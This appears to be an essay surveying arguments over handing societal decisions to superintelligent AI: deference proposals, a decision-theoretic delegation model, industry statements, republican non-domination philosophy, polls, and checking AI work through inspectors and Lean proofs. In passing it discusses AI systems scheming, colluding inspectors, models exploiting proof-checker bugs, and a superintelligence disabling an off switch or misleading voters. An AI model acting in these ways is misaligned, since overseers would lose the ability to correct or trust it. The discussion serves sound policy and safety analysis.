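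Greenblatt and Stastny would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and no cleverer than top human experts, because cleverer systems would be harder to supervise and more likely to scheme. Even expert-level systems might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so each could do two and a half years' work in a month. Greenblatt and Stastny think that such systems, given a good start and a lead of about a month over rival projects, would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks.

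Greenblatt and Stastny hope that good systems would make their successors wiser and better aligned as well as more capable. They call the range of starting points from which this would happen the "basin of good deference", and admit that nobody knows how hard it is to get into. Staying there also takes effort. Suppose it takes four months of research to build a more capable generation of systems, and another two to make that generation trustworthy. A rival that starts one month later but skips the extra work will finish after five months, a month ahead of the careful project. The careful project needs a lead of more than two months, or systems that can get it more time, perhaps by negotiating with the rival.

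Greenblatt and Stastny disagree with Bentham's Bulldog about which decisions people should keep. Under Redwood Research's proposal, some group of humans could still correct the systems and would keep making long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth. Bentham's Bulldog would hand those decisions to systems far cleverer than people. Someone could accept both proposals, one for a crisis and the other for much later. But the first lends little support to the second, because Greenblatt and Stastny would defer to the systems about how to get through a dangerous few years, not about what people should want afterwards.

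In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. LessWrong's page on handoff points readers to the fourth phase of the scenario's alignment roadmap, and Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover anyone has written. A later handover has the advantage of giving people ten more years to study the systems.

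They might also be less free to refuse by then. According to a footnote that a commenter quotes, the average person's real wealth in the scenario grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly through a "Citizen's Dividend". People who owed nearly all their income to an economy built by AI could hardly risk opposing the AI. If dependence forms in the way the five-step argument describes, a society that waits until it knows enough to hand over decisions willingly may no longer have much choice.

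### Delegating one decision and delegating all of them

People often hand decisions to someone whose interests differ from theirs. An investor may use a financial adviser who charges more than she would like, because the adviser is better at investing. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out mathematically when this makes sense with an AI system. They consider three factors:

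- Accuracy is how well the system's beliefs match the facts.
- Alignment is how closely its objectives match those of the person delegating.
- Reach is the set of options open to it, which affects the decisions it comes to face.

A hypothetical hospital illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and alignment. It makes 100 kidney decisions a year and measures the harm from mistakes in years of life, or in anything it values equally. Its doctors misjudge the medical facts in 20 cases, and each mistake does five years of harm. An AI system misjudges them in only five cases, but it gives waiting time less weight than the hospital would like. This changes ten decisions, and the hospital counts each change as two years of harm.

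The hospital also considers using the system to schedule hip operations, where the medical facts are simple and waiting time is most of what matters. Patients lose ten years to mistakes about those facts if doctors decide and five if the system does, but the system neglects waiting time, which now changes 40 decisions.

| Decision | Who decides | Mistakes of fact | Mistakes of value | Total cost |
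|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | Doctors | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Kidneys | AI system | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Hips | Doctors | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hips | AI system | 5 | 80 | 85 |

The hospital should let the system allocate kidneys, despite its faulty values, and let its doctors allocate hip operations. If it had to hand over both decisions or neither, it should hand over neither, because a total of 130 years would be lost under the system and 110 under the doctors.

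The system's range of options could change the answer again. Suppose it could also save 50 years of life a year by arranging kidney swaps between dozens of hospitals, in chains too complicated for the staff to organise. Handing over both decisions would then lose a net 80 years, compared with 110 under the doctors. Herrmann and colleagues give a simpler example, in which Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and choose whether to open boxes of prizes and penalties. Alice has access to three boxes and would average 0.67 points a box. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, and would average 1.9. Alice should let Bob choose for her even if he charges a point per box. Having more options can also do harm, since a capable system may be able to use methods, such as sophisticated manipulation, that a hospital would never want anyone to use.

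It takes far more to justify delegating *every* decision. If the person and the system share the same values, Herrmann and colleagues show, drawing on earlier work, that she should be willing to delegate any possible decision only if she totally trusts the system. Total trust means that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

her expectation of X, given that the system expects at least t, is at least t.

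If she learns that the system expects a treatment to add at least ten years to a patient's life, she must expect at least ten years too. The same must hold for share prices, wars and everything else. A patient might trust a system that much about medicine, but hardly anyone trusts a person or a machine that much about everything.

If the system's values may differ from hers, she also has to agree with its preferences almost completely. Suppose she knew exactly what the system believed and wanted, and still preferred one option where it preferred another. If she faced a choice between only those two options, she would lose by delegating it. The hospital would lose whenever it preferred the patient who had waited longer and the system chose one who would gain slightly more years of life.

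The proof assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences, which real AI systems may not. Herrmann and colleagues reasonably think that such inconsistency makes the problem harder, since people would know less about what they were trusting.

The result doesn't quite refute Alexander's fifth arrangement, because the theorem covers every decision that anyone could devise, while people who hand over control face only the decisions that come up. For those, they can add up the expected gains and losses, as the hospital did when it considered both lists together, and a total handover might pass. But the gains and losses are hard to estimate. A hospital can use figures from last year's patients, but nobody has comparable figures for a superintelligence in charge of a civilisation, and its reach would create decisions that people have never had to consider. So the result favours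 handing over one kind of decision at a time, which Greenblatt and Stastny call partial deference, rather than everything at once.

### Who holds the view and who denies it

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard that many people who expect a handover don't want one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said its adherents agree that this is inevitable, but not that it is good. Ball despises the idea and thinks they have overestimated how fast AI displaces people, since employment has held up well so far. But he also said that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, society might have to give up many basic principles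 of liberalism. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Teslo quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who fits Ball's description. He told her that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see where else humanity would end up after superintelligence, and that AI rule was much better than everyone dying.

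On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it could do so safely. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and that Amodei has often argued in public for human control.

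Mills also collected public remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei told the New York Times that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

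Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he added that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his previous remarks.

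His distinction between tasks and government explains most of those remarks. Someone can want AI to drive ambulances without wanting it to run the country. It explains the passage about distributing resources less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he raised this only as a possibility. The distinction may also be hard to maintain, as the finance minister's budget shows.

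Readers of Amodei's work disagree about whether he supports handing control to AI. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's support for handover can reasonably be inferred from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Based on a 2025 interview, Parekh lists one of those leaders, co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff". But Brown may not want a handoff even if he expects one, and the interview is weak evidence of Amodei's views. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, but thinks most AI companies know handover is a bad solution and have nothing better to offer. If so, their leaders could sincerely oppose a handover while building the systems that would bring it about. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes the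 related complaint that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people.

Others in the industry have also publicly rejected handover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denied that the silent consensus exists, and that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to use AI monitoring to stay in control. AI companies compete, and promising human control is good publicity for any of them. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because their products automate work just as his do, but a reader could fairly suspect the same of his own denial.

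The only estimate of how common the view is comes from one of its critics. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo based this informed impression on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, and people with strong views may have been more eager to discuss the subject with her. Her estimate also includes people who are merely resigned to a handover. Connor Williams cites the same figure as the share who *support* one, which probably overstates support. A survey would have to ask people separately whether they expect a handover and whether they want one.

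## The case against dependence on even a good system

Raz and Alexander judge an authority by how well people fare under it. Philosophers in an older tradition also judge it by what it could do to people if it chose. By that standard, people living under a superintelligence that nobody could overrule would have lost something important, even if it treated them well forever.

### The slave of a kindly master

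The philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive this tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he explained it with the Roman example of a slave who has a kind master. The slave might spend every day as he likes, but only because his master allows it, and he could do nothing if the master changed his mind. The Romans considered him unfree, and Pettit agrees.

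The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines liberty in this sense as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power. "Arbitrary" here means roughly "unchecked", so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder always uses it well.

Pettit (2024) argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that a person isn't free if someone else can take away her options at will, even if he never does. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them doing what they want to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin compared a person's options to doors, and thought that a free person needs all of them open, including those she has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that there mustn't be a doorkeeper who can shut them at will, because she would then get through only with his permission.

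In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Someone interferes with a choice by removing, penalising or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. For Pettit, people need only enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Social pressure is sometimes sufficient, as when a rich man leaves his neighbours alone because he'd hate to be shunned.

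A follower of Berlin could reply that a power nobody will ever use takes away no one's freedom. The example of the slave may seem convincing partly because real masters were seldom reliably kind. If the master's kindness were certain, it would be harder to say what the slave was missing.

### A benevolent system that nobody could overrule

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. He begins with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow thinks this would be a disaster even if the computers were excellent owners.

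Suppose a system runs a country's hospitals, courts and power stations, and interferes in people's lives only for their own good. Sparrow argues that such a system would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Its use of power would be compatible with people's freedom only if they could resist it when they disagreed with it about what was good for them.

The system might instead ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, more like a civil service than a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this. But a legitimate government has to listen to its citizens and give them reasons, and they must be able to stop it if those reasons don't convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could consult people every day and still leave them no way to make it comply.

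A system's designers might also guarantee that it would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he holds that a system that could harm people if it wanted to still dominates them, and that only one that couldn't act against their interests would leave them free. He doubts anyone could build such a system, and thinks permanently locking in a machine's idea of human interests would be dangerous because the idea might be wrong.

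This last step is the least convincing because it relies on a sharp difference between a system that will certainly never want to hurt people and one that can't. People don't clearly separate the two in ordinary speech, as when they say that a decent man *couldn't* torture a child. Sparrow's earlier steps don't need that distinction, and they apply to any system whose good behaviour is merely likely.

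Whether a superintelligence could dominate people also depends on what kind of thing it is. For Pettit, only an agent that is aware of its power can dominate, so a flood can ruin a town without dominating it. If a superintelligence were not such an agent, the complaint of domination would apply instead to whoever owned it or could give it instructions.

Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit discusses, thinks subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy, is a more serious wrong than subjection to an alien power. He accepts that such subjection may also be objectionable, but considers it a less obvious evil. He holds that subordination can exist only between natural persons, and that it would be a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. If the same is true of machines, a superintelligence that ruled everyone alike would make nobody inferior, and might even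 free people from human bosses. People who mostly dislike having superiors would then have less to fear from AI rule than people who dislike having any master.

### Knowing better and having a right to rule

Even people who don't care about unchecked power might ask what would entitle a system to use it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund examined the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Its defenders argue that political questions have better and worse answers, that a few people know those answers better than the rest, and that those few should therefore rule. To an expert who makes this argument, Estlund replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He was prepared to grant the first two claims but denied that the third follows from them.

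Knowing what the family next door should eat doesn't entitle a nutritionist to lock their fridge. She would need some further justification, and Estlund thought that any justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Proposals for rule by experts tend to fail this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

A superintelligence might pass the test in medicine, where a long run of cures would be hard to dispute. It would have much more trouble in ethics, because a utilitarian and a devout Catholic would look for different things in a moral judge, and a record that impressed one might appal the other. Estlund gives results some weight, since he defends democracy partly on the grounds that it tends to decide better than chance. But it doesn't follow that people must give up democracy whenever something else decides better.

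This conflicts with Raz's account, on which a system that helps people act on their own reasons could have authority over them. The two views are closest when people can agree on what counts as success. Doctors who all want to save as many lives as possible share a standard for judging a system, unlike citizens who disagree about how to weigh the young against the old.

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, adapted Estlund's argument to computers in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He argued that a public decision is legitimate only if citizens can take part in and understand the procedure behind it, and that algorithms can undermine both. For example, a tax office might use software to choose whom to audit. If nobody can say why it chose a particular baker, the baker can't dispute the reason, and voters can't debate whether it was a good one.

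Danaher considered two responses. People could resist such systems and lose the benefits, or accommodate them, for instance by requiring human review or using technology to improve people's own understanding. He doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value. For example, a human reviewer who can't follow a decision can sign off on it but participates little in making it.

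Danaher was writing about far weaker systems than today's. Superintelligence could worsen the problem if its decisions are much harder to follow, or ease it if it is much better at explaining them.

### What those who govern owe in explanation

In "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation", the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that anyone who governs has a duty to explain how they make decisions, including how any computer systems they rely on affect the result. He holds that people with power over others need proper authority to hold it and must use it through fair procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell whether those conditions are met, which they can't do without an explanation.

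Lazar thinks the powerful owe this explanation to the whole political community, not only to the person whose case they decided. In the kidney example, the 60-year-old whom the system passed over might be satisfied to hear that the younger patient stood to gain 17 more years. But the 60-year-old can't waive other citizens' claim to know who authorised the hospital to count years of life at all, and whether it applied the same rule to everyone.

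So understanding a system's reasoning can matter to its legitimacy even if it makes little difference to whether people come to depend on it. A country could come to need a system for its budgets and courts, for all the reasons in the five-step argument, and never be able to tell whether the system had any right to decide. Good results wouldn't establish that right. The insurer's calculation, in which reviewing every claim cost more than it saved, would also be incomplete for a court, because judges spend a lot of time writing out their reasons, mainly for purposes other than reducing errors.

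Lazar's requirement is that citizens know which principles the kidney system applies, who chose them, and whether the system really applies them. They don't need to follow its arithmetic, so the requirement is less demanding than it may sound. A hospital could provide much of this information today.

The requirement becomes hard to meet if a system's moral judgement is good because it goes beyond any principles that people could grasp. An explanation simple enough for them to follow might then leave out what decided the case. On Lazar's account, such a system shouldn't govern, however good its judgement is. Someone who thinks only results matter will find this perverse, but in Lazar's defence, it is strange to call a government legitimate if nobody living under it could tell it apart from an illegitimate one.

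### Teslo and Zhou

Two critics made related complaints about handover in November 2026, and neither presents them as academic philosophy.

In "Handing over humanity", Ruxandra Teslo is most troubled by the futures that AI's builders hope for. She describes the people in them as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a future, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also wonders how people would remain useful to one another once machines did the work, and concludes that the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also says that a permanent transfer of authority could stop later generations from shaping their own choices.

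Teslo doesn't claim to know whether any of this will happen. She argues that the people building the technology sincerely expect it, and that everyone else should join the debate while they still can.

Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the blog *Tracing Woodgrains*, begins *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) by describing how he kept noticing Claude's prose in other people's slides and emails, reading predictions of an AI-run future, and feeling that he didn't want it. He says he is no specialist, but with a daughter about to be born, he can't stay silent and wants to put "I do not consent" on record.

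Zhou's main argument is that there is no single human will for a machine to carry out. Each person is a coalition of competing wishes, and so is each society. No settlement can satisfy all of them, so a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He concludes that nobody could trust any single force with authority over all those wills, or would owe it allegiance. This directly challenges Yudkowsky's method, which assumes that a system could work out what people would ideally want.

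Zhou's argument has to rest on the word "permanent", because every government disappoints somebody. A party that loses an election obeys the winners partly because it can win the next one. The argument is therefore strong against a handover that nobody could reverse, but weaker against something like putting a system in charge of interest rates for five years.

Zhou also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him as the author of his unpublished essays, or of as few as ten or twelve messages. He takes this mostly as a sign that his style is his own. Pettit's account gives a reason to worry about this ability, because anonymous writing is one way for people to criticise the powerful without being identified and punished.

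### Public opinion on AI rule

Polls can't establish whether AI rule would be wrong, but they do bear on whether people have agreed to it.

In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people in online panels whether AI, if it became more intelligent than humans, would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people". Of those asked, 69% chose harmful and 17% chose beneficial. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, objected that the pollster had led with a "science-fiction hypothetical" and buried an almost even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future, 44% to 41%. That complaint about emphasis is fair, but the question has a different limitation for the argument about good systems, because people who expect harm haven't said what they would think of a superintelligence that did none.

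*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports on a later Blue Rose survey that asked more directly about futures AI companies describe as success. The firm surveyed slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults. By Teslo's summary, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo reads this as a rejection of AI "gone right", but some respondents may not have believed that it would go right.

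The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. That explanation is close to Estlund's view that being right doesn't give anyone authority over others. When CIP asked how people would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them and only 8.4% chose a human doing so. About half wanted to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

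CIP's 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but they don't represent the world's population, because CIP recruited them online and 67% were under 35. The answers also seem to vary a lot with the question or the sample. In this survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, while CIP's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a similar question about local representatives. It also reports that 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

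Americans are also wary of delegating particular decisions to AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, weighted to match the population. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, which is roughly the kidney decision. Between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved in those decisions at all.

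Opposition like this may not prevent dependence. In the same survey, 72% of respondents had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. Patients who oppose AI prescribing in a survey might still use it if the alternative were a three-month wait.

### The institutions people already live under

Defenders of AI rule can point out that hardly anyone rules themselves now. A citizen can't overrule her central bank or her supreme court, and if the army turned on her, she couldn't stop it. Some of Pettit's critics go further and argue that if the mere power to interfere takes away freedom, any large enough group of her neighbours already dominates her, because they could gang up on her. They conclude that no society could be free by that standard.

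Republican theorists reasonably answer that citizens are secure enough if they can contest decisions and share control of the state on equal terms. Someone who loses a fair planning dispute can see the loss as bad luck rather than as another person's will imposed on her. The number of people in existing institutions also helps, because they would have to cooperate to abuse their power and can refuse. If a million copies of one AI system guarded a country, its citizens would be relying on a single set of motives.

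Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, offers a different defence. He observes that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God, who could also interfere with people whenever he chose, so anyone who would like a good God to exist must think some domination is acceptable. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy alien civilisations to protect its luxuries. A friendly superintelligence that could stop this would dominate humanity, but most people would prefer that it stepped in. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to interfere for the right reasons. He compares this to parents' power over their children.

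The example shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters. But much of its force comes from the reader knowing in advance that the system is right. People living under such a system would see only that it had blocked something they had decided to do. Parents also prepare their children to do without them, but Luck never describes the system preparing to leave. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

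Patients in the previous section's invented hospital would also lose a total of 55 years of life each year if it refused the kidney system on principle. It's hard to justify a patient's death to his family on the grounds of non-domination, especially if they never felt dominated.

The critics don't have to say that. A hospital that uses a kidney system under a law that parliament can change, with managers who could switch it off next month, hasn't put anyone under an unchecked power. Pettit's objection applies to systems that nobody can stop, and Lazar's to systems that nobody can explain. Both leave room for much useful AI. The hard cases arise if thousands of sensible delegations like this one add up to a system that people can no longer refuse. The critics would then have to accept some loss of life to keep control, and they should say how much. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances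 in which people should agree to become AI's pets, though he insists that this is a threat and not a promise.

### Consent, exit and recall

A majority vote would not fully answer the objection that a superintelligence would be ruling people without their permission. If 70% of a country voted to put one in charge permanently, the other 30% would have no later election to win, and nobody born afterwards would have had a say. Even the majority's consent would not keep them free. A man who signs himself into slavery is still a slave, and on Pettit's account a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even if she welcomes it.

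Estlund thought that people could sometimes be under an authority they had refused. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger says he doesn't accept her authority, but Estlund argued that she has it anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse it. A superintelligence directing the response to a deadly pandemic might have authority on the same grounds. But the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, so the example supports emergency powers much better than permanent rule.

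A superintelligence could also make consent meaningless fairly easily. It could mislead voters, which Pettit would count as interference in its own right. Even if it never lied, people who had grown up under its rule might approve of it, as Berlin's prisoner came to appreciate prison, and their approval would then be poor evidence that they were free.

A right of exit gives people more protection, because it doesn't depend on what they said in the past. A worker with two other job offers has little reason to fear her boss. Likewise, someone who dislikes one hospital's system could go to another hospital that uses a different system or none. But exit gives little protection from a system that runs a whole society. If that system controlled the army, a group that moved to the countryside to live without AI would stay independent only as long as the system allowed.

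A power of recall, meaning that people acting together could remove the system, comes closest to the check that Sparrow says freedom requires. It is also popular. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. To answer the objection, the switch would have to work whether or not the system cooperated. Otherwise people would still depend on the system, as in the doorkeeper example.

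A hostile superintelligence could make the power of recall useless by disabling the switch, and a persuasive one could talk people out of using it. A perfectly obedient system could have the same effect just by being useful. The finance minister has every legal right to reject the system's budget, but she signs because she can't manage without it. Nobody has threatened her, so on Pettit's definitions her need for the system isn't domination. But a population that needs a system that badly has lost its check on whatever the system does next, because the power of recall protects people only while they could manage without the system, and that gets harder as they depend on it more.

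## The case for staying in charge by checking results

The power to recall a superintelligent system is little use to people who can't tell when to use it. Some AI researchers and executives think people could tell, and could stay in charge without understanding how such systems think, as long as they could check what the systems do. A city council works this way when it hires one engineer to design a bridge and another to inspect it, even if nobody on the council can read the drawings.

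### Barak and Altman on lasting control

Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, argues for this view in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He thinks a future controlled by AI, or by a few unelected people, would be bad even if everyone were materially well off. Some AI designers hope to prevent such a future by giving systems a good character, so that they would refuse to help anyone seize power. Barak values good character but expects it to fail as the main defence. A system in a classified facility knows little beyond what its users show it, so it would struggle to recognise that an order was part of a coup. He also doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets whenever it judges it should, because he thinks neither an AI system nor its makers should make that decision.

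The same limits that make AI systems unsuited to acting as heroes could make them good inspectors. Engineers can erase an AI inspector's memory after an inspection, so a government could show it secrets it would never show a human. Officials also can't hide wrongdoing from it by handing over more documents than a person could read. Barak therefore wants watchdogs, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems of their own. On this view, people don't have to match a superintelligence's reasoning, because they can rely on other systems to find out what it has done.

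The plan depends on the inspectors being honest. Barak thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", which means that a model may do its task badly, or cheat at it, but doesn't secretly pursue some unrelated goal. If that's right, a model told to do a job and a model told to inspect it won't conspire, and adding inspectors helps. Suppose each of three inspectors misses one bad action in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss

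0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or eight bad actions in a thousand. If they all have the same blind spot, they will miss 200. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so real inspectors are probably somewhere in between.

Barak admits that scheming could emerge in more capable systems. According to Mowshowitz, he wrote in a later post that people would quickly lose control on the current path. Keeping control would require a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz liked the post but complained that it amounts to improving existing techniques and hoping for the best.

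OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*. In early November he added that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Later that month he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*.

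At the end of the month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on these limits, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

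A limit relative to people makes sense if people plan to stay in control by checking, since a wide enough gap could defeat any checker. It's harder to say how to measure the gap. The statement refers to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among eight words. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved and asked other companies to do the same. That could help track how fast models are improving, but it doesn't measure how well people can check them.

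### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a mathematician sees ten plausible moves at each step. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of moves, and nearly all of them fail to prove the theorem. Someone who has the proof only has to check that each of its 20 steps is valid.

In Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, a small program called the kernel applies fixed rules to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on why the author chose a step, or on whether the author was brilliant, incompetent or a machine trying to deceive people.

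The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took Levent Alpöge months of work with Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 035*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran several checkers on the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that one checker accepted the whole proof in three minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and that another took about 28 minutes. The faster one examined 1,468,418 definitions and results. A person spending a minute on each, 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, would need about 12 years.

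Only some kinds of work are much easier to check than to produce. A proof contains everything the checker needs, but most advice doesn't. If a system recommends a tax cut, a reviewer has to reconstruct the evidence for it, which could take as long as writing a recommendation from scratch. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore lists "verifiability" among the features that should decide how people delegate a task. People can delegate a mathematical proof to a system they don't trust at all, but for open-ended research they need either a trustworthy system or a lot of expensive oversight.

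### What the Riemann check guarantees

Eight days before Alpöge released the proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret such results in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He set out four questions to ask about any proof that an AI has written in Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, answered all four within a day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

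- **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by it?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement and not some other one?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

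The last question became more pressing in 2026, because AI models got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. People worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he hasn't seen a model try this without being told to, but he built con-leche, the checker that took three minutes, with its own proof of correctness. If standard set theory is sound, con-leche can't accept a false proof.

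People are left with very little to judge for themselves. The statement that Sutherland checked is one line long:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s isn't −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A number theorist can compare that line, and Mathlib's definition of the function ζ, with what Riemann conjectured. She can then rely on 17 million lines without reading them.

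Even a one-line statement can be wrong, though. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally easy to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept the proof and people may think they have learned something important.

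Longer statements leave more room for mistakes. An AI system built by the company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He also found about 38 results, out of the 290 or so that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Torres describes a related problem with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, where Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Readers who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have believed claims that nobody had checked.

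### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

A valid proof can still teach people almost nothing. Alpöge's proof had more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained any comments. Three days after the release, he admitted that he had padded the page count for a written version to 250,000 as a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was 60,000 pages.

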